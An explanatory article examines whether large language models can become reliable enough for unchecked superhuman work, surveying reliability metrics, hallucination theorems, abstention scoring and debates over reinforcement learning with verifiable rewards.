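# Can large language models become reliable enough for superhuman work that nobody checks?

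## What does it mean to rely on AI work without checking it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by browsing the web, editing files or running code. These systems now outperform every person in some fields but fall well short of people in others. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 as able to solve Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar award, but unable to do a video editor's job.

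The same systems make mistakes. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, interviewed its users in 159 countries. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that their most common concern was unreliability, including the work of checking answers. If people must check everything a model produces, their speed and skill at checking limit what they can get out of it, however able the model becomes.

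### How a language model is made

Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. During pre-training, the network predicts the next piece of text in billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The result is called a base model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

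*Statistical Inference and (In)correctness* (2026), a plain-language explainer, describes such training as aiming for guesses that match the known answers as closely as possible, "at least on average". A good average doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct. The process that produces true sentences can also produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

Post-training then refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as a collection of medical images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the training procedure rewards the desirable ones. The reward can come from human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check, such as a test that runs a piece of code (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). An automatic check rewards any answer that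 passes, even one unlike anything a person has written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs.

### Accuracy and reliability

Suppose two systems process insurance claims and each gets 90% of them right. System A fails on all foreign-currency claims, which make up a tenth of the total, and handles the rest correctly. System B fails on one claim in ten at random. A's owner can send the foreign-currency claims to a person and leave the rest unchecked, but B's owner doesn't know which claims to send.

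Systems A and B differ in reliability, which is how consistently and predictably a system gets things right. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measure one part of reliability by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², and the system's score is the average over all tasks. System A either always succeeds or always fails on a given claim, so it scores 1. System B has p = 0.9 on every claim, so it scores 0.8², or 0.64. B has only about a 59% chance of getting the same claim right five times in a row. A system that failed every time would also score 1, because the measure deliberately leaves out accuracy.

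A has an advantage only once someone has found the pattern in its errors. Until then, it gets all the foreign claims wrong in the same way, and running it again doesn't reveal the problem. B's errors vary between runs, so running it three times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy from 90% to about 97%, if its failures are independent.

Besides consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take three other dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering: robustness, predictability and safety. A robust agent handles changes that shouldn't matter, so if it books the right flight for "Friday morning", it should also do so for "Friday AM". Predictability is how well a system can identify when it is likely to fail. It includes calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. An agent that is right 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence is badly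 calibrated. Safety, in their narrow use of the word, is about how much damage failures do. If two agents each fail on a fifth of their tasks, one that misnames folders is safer than one that deletes shared documents.

Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They accept that a model that is never wrong would be reliable, since perfect accuracy leaves no room for variation, but they deny that this helps with real models.

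### Two senses of "superhuman"

People can judge some superhuman work even though it is faster or better than their own. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman skill at the board game Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) attributes this to the rules of the game, which serve as a perfect judge. People can see who won without understanding the moves. The reasoning behind such work may well be opaque even when the result is plain. *Where AI Provides Value* credits some superhuman performance to systems that weigh more interacting factors than a person could trace, often many billions in a modern neural network.

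Other work is hard for people to judge even after it is finished. It might take a decade to see whether a company's long-range strategy worked, and nobody could then rerun the decade with a different one. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* says that people can no longer reliably grade superhuman work in science, strategy, law and medicine. That is too broad a claim about whole fields, since a blood test can confirm a diagnosis and an experiment can refute a theory. It fits particular tasks within them, where the answer comes late, is expensive to obtain or never becomes clear.

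### Four ways to rely on an output

Unverified work is output that somebody uses even though no person or machine has checked that particular item. The term covers some very careful practices as well as very careless ones.

The cautious course is to check every item, which is roughly what chatbot makers ask users to do. In *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz (2026) collects their notices: the makers of Gemini and Claude tell users to double-check responses, and the maker of ChatGPT tells them to check "important info". Lefkowitz wonders how a user would know which information is important. The verifier, meaning whatever does the checking, can be a person, a test, a proof checker or another model. The remaining danger is false acceptance, where the verifier passes a wrong output.

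Checking a random tenth of the outputs takes less work than checking them all, but it leaves about nine-tenths of the errors in use, so its main benefit is an estimate of the error rate. By a standard rule of thumb, if n randomly chosen items contain no errors, the true rate is probably below about 3/n (with 95% confidence), which is 1% for 300 items. Checking the doubtful outputs instead would catch more errors, if there is some way to identify them. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) tests this approach when only 10%, 20% or 30% of outputs can be checked. It argues that the wording of an answer cannot separate grounded statements from confident fabrication, and that a numerical measure of the model's uncertainty does better.

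People can also trust a system because others have tested it, as most do with medicines and lifts. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) recounts a thought experiment about this by the mathematician Terence Tao. An AI system produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial (the large trial that precedes approval), but no human understands how the system found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it. Critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course accept. Their answer is reasonable, but it depends on the trial. The patient doesn't need to understand the treatment, but somebody must have tested it on people similar enough to the patient.

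Finally, people trust output with no evidence, often without noticing. Rabanser and colleagues retell the case of an Air Canada customer who asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares and read in its reply that he could claim the discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral, but the airline refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow it. Air Canada argued that he should have verified the information elsewhere. A Canadian tribunal rejected that defence and ordered the airline to pay damages.

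Good presentation makes it easy to trust work in this way. *LLM verification* (2025) models a reader who cares about quality, q, but sees only s = q + p, where p is polish. When polish took a lot of effort, it tended to accompany quality, so s was a fair guide to q. Once language models make polish easy to produce, s is a much weaker guide, and the reader has to rely on something else, such as the author's reputation.

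### What other fields demand first

Engineers in several industries have set numerical limits on how often a system may fail if people are to depend on it. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Aviation sorts hazards into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and sets a permitted probability for each, with looser targets for less serious failures.

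Industrial plants grade automatic protection, such as an emergency shutdown, by safety integrity level (SIL). For the strictest level, SIL 4, Rabanser and colleagues give a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, but the underlying standard sets a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 for each time the protection has to act. For protection that works continuously, the range is one dangerous failure per 100 million to one billion hours.

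An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks fails on one in ten. Comparing that rate directly with aircraft failure rates would be unfair, because the units differ and most failed office tasks endanger nobody. How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much harm a failure would do and who is there to catch it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% agent that fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its suggestions before they take effect, but would be unacceptable working alone.

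These numbers are also hard to calculate for AI agents. Classical reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, engineers need a clear definition of failure, a known pattern of use and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are still ill-defined for agents, which may meet any web page, tool or instruction. Testing alone also could not show that a system meets such targets. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of one failure per billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. Aviation therefore also relies on rules for how engineers design and analyse software, and no comparable analysis yet connects a language model's training to its behaviour in use.

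### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on unverified superhuman work from language models runs in five steps.

1. Models are reliable where their training data is dense.
2. Superhuman work lies where human data runs out.
3. Errors there are frequent and hard to predict.
4. So each output must be checked.
5. Checking costs about as much as the work itself, or nobody can do it.

If all five hold, superhuman output is either untrustworthy or too expensive, and a larger model of the same kind offers no way out.

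In a podcast interview quoted in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard grants that models combine what they have learned in creative ways, but denies that they can extrapolate outside the training distribution, the range of material they learned from. One reply in the same discussion is that if "inside" the distribution includes every recombination of everything ever written, it is unclear what would count as outside.

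The second step follows because human data is a record of what people have managed so far. Reinforcement learning can get around this limit by having a system with a trustworthy check generate its own training data, as AlphaGo Zero did.

The third step comes from a suspicion that this remedy works only where checking is easy. *A Bear Case*, a forecast from before the release of GPT-5, predicted that reinforcement learning would not meaningfully generalise beyond easily verified domains. It also expected nothing paradigm-shifting from GPT-6, a prediction that now looks wrong. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that models are also improving rapidly at hard-to-check tasks and are only a couple of years behind on them.

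The fourth step makes a rule of chatbot makers' advice to check outputs. Its opponents point out that people already depend on tested systems without inspecting their individual outputs, and that limited checking can focus on the outputs most likely to be wrong.

Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, describes a worker who does not know whether an error exists, where it might be or when to stop looking (Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work keeps falling, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. The main reply is that some work is much easier to check than to do. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of a computer program, which may be hard to write but which a computer can compile and run against tests almost automatically.

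## Does reliability depend on what the training data covers?

The sceptical argument starts from the claim that models are reliable where their training data is dense. A mathematical proof supports this claim for facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. A model that never saw the date in training cannot work it out from grammar, arithmetic or other people's birthdays. But pre-training rewards text that resembles the data, in which people state birthdays without hesitation, so the model produces a date, which is almost always wrong. A larger network or a cleaner dataset would not help, because neither would contain the missing date. Sceptics extend the point to superhuman work, which consists largely of things that nobody has yet written down.

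The proof covers the birthdays. Whether the extension works depends on how the proof works.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a lower limit on how often a base model must state falsehoods of this kind. It assumes ideal conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, such as who ate what for lunch and where. Even then, good prediction does not prevent false statements. For example, a phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" after "Alexa had a tuna", but a program that used the same probabilities to write whole sentences about people's lunches would produce plausible sentences that were nearly all false.

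The theorem applies to calibrated models, which are, roughly, models that produce each group of statements as often as that group occurs in real text. Real text always contains some facts that are missing from the training data, so a similar share of a calibrated model's output must be statements that are missing too. Almost all of that share is false, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones among those missing from the data and the model can't distinguish between them.

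Kalai and Vempala estimate the share with a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. They count the items that appear exactly once in a sample and divide by the sample size. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 1,000 sightings, and 50 species appear only once. The chance that the next bird is of a new species is then about 5%. The estimate works because any of the 1,000 sightings could have come last, and 50 of them would have been of a new species if they had.

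If half of all lunch posts in the data appear only once, about half of the lunch posts a calibrated model writes would be false. The proof also assumes that no unseen fact is far more likely than the others, because a model could guess such a fact.

### Generating is at least as hard as judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result from arbitrary facts to errors in general. Their central idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They define a recognition test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold and rejecting it otherwise. With a suitable threshold, the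 model's error rate as a generator obeys

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the share of the model's own output that is erroneous;
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the classifier gets wrong;
- V is the set of plausible valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes;
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold, which is 1/|E|, and the share of real text that does.

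To prove the bound, suppose the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output. Suppose the classifier also rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of real text. Statements below the threshold must then make up at least a tenth of the model's output, minus the gap δ. At most |V|/|E| of that output is valid, because there are |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is errors. Adding the two amounts of error gives the bound. The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid statements each make up half of the test.

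When a person's birthday is missing from the data, a calibrated model that must name a date gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364 because 364 dates are wrong. Every date falls below it, so δ is zero and the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It misclassifies only the valid date, which makes err_iiv ½. The bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

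For a whole population, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of birthday statements in the training data, and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of them that give a birthday found nowhere else in the data. The formula includes a 2 because "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer. If 20% of 100 million statements are singletons, the middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated base model would get at least 18% of its birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20%, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

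Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how much is missing from it, not that models get those facts wrong. The errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared, and each person counts toward the error rate in proportion to how often their birthday comes up. Einstein's comes up often, and models seldom get it wrong.

Pre-training keeps δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such improvements. This argument doesn't depend on the network's design or on whether it produces text one token at a time. So the sceptics are right that coverage limits reliability for arbitrary facts and base models.

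### Where the theorems stop

Most superhuman work deals with facts that follow from other facts, rather than arbitrary ones. A proof follows from axioms, and a program's behaviour follows from its code. Kalai and Vempala call such facts "systematic" and treat them separately. Their example is that 572 is less than 120,523. That comparison may not appear in the training data, but a model that has learned the rule can still get it right. They find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on systematic facts. A gap in the data does harm only if everything else the model has learned does not determine the answer.

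A model may fail to learn a rule even when there is one to learn. The 2025 bound covers errors of every kind, and err_iiv can be large even with plenty of data if the model is poor. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. After "she lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model cannot use "she" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because the pronoun is too far back. On a pair of such sentences, one about a woman and one about a man, it errs at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

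In a newer example, the model DeepSeek-V3 counted 2 or 3 Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the improvement came from the method. Other questions have a definite answer that no feasible computation can find, such as the content of a strongly encrypted message.

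Frequent coverage in the training data does not guarantee reliability either. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, yet the theorem does not predict them, because titles of books and articles usually appear many times in a large dataset. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

The theorems do apply to superhuman work wherever it depends on specific facts. For example, a model writing a treatment plan may reason flawlessly about a drug but miss a patient's allergy because it appears in no record. If the model fills that gap with a plausible guess, it repeats the birthday error, and being better at pharmacology would not prevent it.

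A system can also escape the bound by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe one that consists of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would be terrible at predicting text. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI says in its summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can avoid false answers by abstaining.

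### Staying valid by covering less

A separate line of theory studies a drawback similar to that of abstaining. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) analyses a game between a generator and an opponent. The opponent secretly picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of strings, from a countable list of candidates (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). It then reveals the language's strings one by one, in any order. After each one, the generator must produce a new string from the same language, and nobody tells it whether it succeeded. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that working out which language the opponent picked is impossible in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any countable list, the generator can still reach a point after which all its outputs are valid.

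Suppose there are only two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only those of even length, and the opponent has so far revealed only even-length strings. The generator can't determine which language is the right one, but it can safely produce new strings of even length, since these belong to both. It then leaves out every odd-length string, even if those turn out to be valid. With an infinite list of candidates, the generator may have to keep narrowing its range forever.

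This guarantee has a serious gap for anyone who wants to use outputs unchecked. The generator makes only finitely many mistakes, but nothing signals when it has made the last one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan can specify in advance how many examples the generator needs if the list of candidates is finite, but not in general.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a generator could be both valid, meaning that it doesn't hallucinate, and broad, meaning that it can eventually produce every unseen string of the language. They proved that for most collections of languages it cannot, so a valid generator must miss some of those strings. Their result covers any generator that builds its text piece by piece, as language models do. If such a generator's range matched the language exactly, one could test which strings fall within that range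 and so identify the language, which is impossible for these collections by a line of work going back to Gold.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extends this conclusion to all the formal definitions of breadth in earlier work. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) relaxes those very demanding definitions and finds that a generator can stay valid while covering a positive fraction of the language. If the strings are ranked, say by frequency, that fraction can always reach one half. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) explain that one half is also the limit because the opponent can claim strings as fast as the generator does. They also study coverage within each region of a language, such as a topic or a style. A good overall average can hide regions where the generator produces almost nothing, and for some collections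 no valid generator can avoid such regions.

These are worst-case results in which the opponent chooses the order of the examples. The generator has unlimited time but sees only valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if training also includes strings labeled "wrong", a generator can be both valid and broad for any countable list of candidates. Post-training can supply such examples, and reinforcement learning with an automatic check can supply them in large numbers.

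### Can a model leave its training distribution?

Jeremy Howard's claim is broader than any of these theorems because it covers reasoning as well as arbitrary facts. In the interview from early 2026, he compares a language model to a curve fitted to points. The curve fits well between the points but veers off wildly past the last one. He sees the same thing several times a day in his research, when a model goes from being very clever to missing basic premises about how the world works.

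Howard's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Anthropic had Claude write one for the programming language C, without access to any compiler's source code. Howard calls the result an interpolation between things in the training data, which contains the widely used LLVM compiler many times over. Claude wrote its compiler in Rust, a different language from LLVM's, but reproduced a design choice that LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, now regrets and says nobody else has made.

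The comparison with a curve is imperfect because text has no obvious edge, as data on a single axis does. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every new point lies outside the region that the old points enclose, so by that strict geometric definition, models extrapolate almost every time they answer. If "inside the distribution" instead includes every recombination of existing ideas, a new proof that combines known results counts as inside, and so does much of human science. For example, several research groups often solve an old problem at about the same time, once the last missing idea becomes available.

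The looser definition also makes the claim hard to test. Anyone can say after a failure that the model must have left its distribution, but this explains nothing unless it also predicts failures. Mathematicians had told Howard that AI solutions to open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős only combined closely related results. As Patel describes, GPT-6 can now solve Millennium Prize problems. If that is recombination too, then recombination can produce work that no human had managed, and Howard's limit doesn't rule out superhuman results.

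Tests with small, deliberate changes are more informative, because they define in advance what counts as unfamiliar. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her collaborators gave models analogy puzzles about strings of letters, then altered the order of the alphabet, and found weaknesses. That result may not hold for newer models, but the same method can be used to test them. Some failures instead come from information missing from the prompt, which the user can supply. Users report that a model that seems stupid about their project often does far better once they explain what they want and what they have already tried.

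Howard's observation that quality can drop suddenly matters for unchecked use, whatever explains the drop. It would be much less of a problem if the model reliably abstained when the drop happened.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute much of this guessing to how developers score models. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. Developers compare and select models by such scores, so models still guess after post-training.

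Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At p = 0.8, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so abstaining is better. At p = 0.95, answering earns +0.5. If the question didn't state the penalty, either a cautious model or a bold one could score higher, depending on which penalty the examiner had in mind.

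In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scoring would change which methods developers adopt. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard lowers accuracy because it removes some right answers along with the wrong ones, but it improved every model's score at every penalty when each question stated the scoring rule.

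Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Newer models have replaced all four, and the questions were deliberately obscure, so the experiment is better evidence about incentives than about current performance.

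Scoring explains why developers end up with models that guess. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for the mechanism behind this guessing. They studied ten small open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, just before the first word of an answer. For each question, they took the model's score for the most likely opening of a real answer and subtracted its score for the most likely opening of an abstention. This margin was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The networks therefore carried information about which questions had no answer, but the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

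Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in the earlier layers push towards answering. Those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that uses the activity of these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The test questions either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. A question about someone's birthday is different because it has an answer, but the model doesn't know it.

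### Training models to abstain

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-14B, an open model, on ordinary factual questions, which do have answers. The scoring rule was equivalent to the one above, with thresholds of 65% and 85%. With only the threshold in its prompt, the model attempted 79% of the questions in a trivia test and got 43% of those wrong.

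The main comparison was between two filters for the model's answers. The simpler filter prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is correct and adjusts the resulting probability using questions with known answers. The other, a learned selector, is a version of the model trained further to judge answers.

| Method | Trivia questions answered | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|
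| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Filter based on the model's own judgement | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The selector answered more questions than the simpler filter and made fewer errors on them. Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the answering model itself, but the variations they tried brought no consistent gains. One difficulty they identify is that training compares several attempts at the same question. If the model never abstains in those attempts, a stricter threshold lowers all the rewards equally, and the comparison cancels the change, so the model gets no signal to abstain.

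The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a second set of questions not used in its training. Automatic grading marked 43% of its answers wrong and gave it a score slightly below zero, the score for always abstaining. This grading overstated the errors because it rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. After a partial human review, the score was still just below zero, but too close to distinguish from it. Skill at abstaining can therefore also depend on what the training data covers.

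A simpler approach is to change the prompt and leave the model as it is. *I-CALM* (2026) asks the model for its confidence and states the payoffs for answering and abstaining. No method entirely removes the conflict between avoiding false answers and guaranteeing answers over a large range of questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system that abstains on every input never hallucinates, and uses known results about what computers can and can't compute to describe the trade-off that remains.

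A model also has to abstain much more readily if nobody will check its answers. With t = 0.9, it may answer when it has almost a one in ten chance of being wrong. Keeping that chance below one in a thousand on every answer would require t = 0.999 and a penalty of 999 points for a wrong answer. By the 3/n rule, confirming that even the average error rate is that low would take about 3,000 answers without an error, on questions whose answers somebody already knows. Such questions may be scarce for superhuman work.

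### What retrieval changes

A system that can look up a fact doesn't need to have seen it in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. Kalai and Vempala see a case for using retrieval even if the collection contains only the training data, since a network may fail to store everything it trained on. Retrieval also makes errors easier to catch. If the answer should come from a particular document, a checker can compare it with that document and discard whatever the document doesn't support. For that reason, they see no clear statistical argument that a model must hallucinate about a text it is given.

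Search can still find nothing, and Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when that happens. Search also doesn't necessarily help with mistakes such as miscounting letters, and it passes on any errors in the documents it finds. For superhuman work, search can supply inputs such as a patient's allergies or the results of earlier experiments, but no document contains the new result, so that part still depends on how well the model reasons.

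## Can reinforcement learning make models reliable beyond their training data?

When no document contains the answer, a model has to work it out. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at this without human solutions to imitate, if a computer can check the answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably.

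### One round of practice

The developer starts with a collection of problems and an automatic check, such as an answer key for mathematics or a set of tests for computer programs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem. It chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The check gives an attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
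3. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model makes new attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 128 problems in each round of this loop, with 8 attempts at each problem. A thousand rounds would involve about a million attempts.

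A popular algorithm for the third step, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. This gives the normalised advantage, which sets how strongly the algorithm pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If one attempt in eight passes, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The passing attempt's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65, and each failing attempt's is −0.125/0.33, or about −0.38.

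| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each passing attempt | Advantage of each failing attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success. If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The passing attempt becomes a new training example. A person may have written the problem and its final answer, but the model wrote the reasoning that connects them, and that reasoning may appear nowhere in human text. Over many rounds, the model builds up a collection of these examples.

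This kind of practice does little for arbitrary facts. Suppose a developer used a stranger's birthday as a practice problem. If the model guessed randomly eight times, it would have about a 2% chance of including the right date, and after enough rounds it would learn the date. But the date would have come from the answer key, and learning it wouldn't help the model with anyone else's birthday. "I don't know" also fails an ordinary check, so it gets the same −0.38 as a wrong answer. Unless developers change the reward, practice encourages guessing for the same reason benchmarks do.

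### Which tasks a model can practise

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues in *Verifiability* that a model can practice a task only if the task is resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Fixing a bug in a program meets all three conditions, because a computer can restore the original files, run thousands of copies at once and test each result. A company's ten-year strategy meets none of them. For tasks like that, Karpathy expects models to depend on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from elsewhere.

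In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei similarly proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily the results can be checked. Checking is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

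A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. Wei contrasts this with a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading someone's code for errors is slow, but once a programmer has written good tests, a computer can check any number of solutions.

As evidence, Wei points out that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to check. This is weaker support than it seems, because researchers rarely build benchmarks that are hard to check, which leaves little to compare against. Ease of checking also isn't enough on its own. A computer can instantly test a guess at a long random password, but every guess would fail and none would score higher for being close. Wei's law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so this example doesn't contradict it. Even on solvable tasks, partial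 credit helps, because training can build on a program that passes six tests out of ten.

Wei also points to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking. One problem it worked on was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A machine learning system normally has to work on problems it hasn't seen before. AlphaEvolve can practise on the exact problem people want solved, so its solutions don't have to work for anything else.

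### New abilities or old ones made dependable?

A model learns from its own successes, so it must sometimes succeed before it can improve. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will include a success. Yue and colleagues suspected that training might only make models succeed more often at problems they could already solve.

To test this, they used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the model's average success rate. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

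Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the original models they started from, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematical problems, an original model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of practice problems solved with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model sets an upper bound on what this training can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised that bound.

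Some of the original models' late successes could be luck, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. For 24 of the 25 such problems from a school-level set, the original model gave at least one valid argument.

ProRL, a 2025 project that trained models for much longer, reached a different conclusion. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the longer training kept extending what ProRL's model could solve on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, but that the gains levelled off on others.

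The crossover that both sides were arguing about depends on the statistical test and the length limit. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) re-tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one fell behind its original model by a proper statistical standard, and that result was no longer significant after a correction for running many tests. Length limits also distorted the comparison, because original models tend to ramble and an unfinished attempt counts as a failure. One limit cut off 31% of an original model's attempts but only 12% of its trained version's. For this pair, the crossover was absent under a tight limit but statistically well supported under a generous one.

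Yang then gave four trained models 1,060 new competition problems and ample room to finish. The two smaller models, with 1.5 billion weights each, fell behind. One of them, ProRL's model, led by 11.4 percentage points with one attempt but trailed by 2.1 with 128. The two larger models, with 7 billion weights each, showed no reliable loss. In Yang's own training runs, all four versions trained with GRPO fell behind after about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. The effect therefore occurs in some models but doesn't hold in general.

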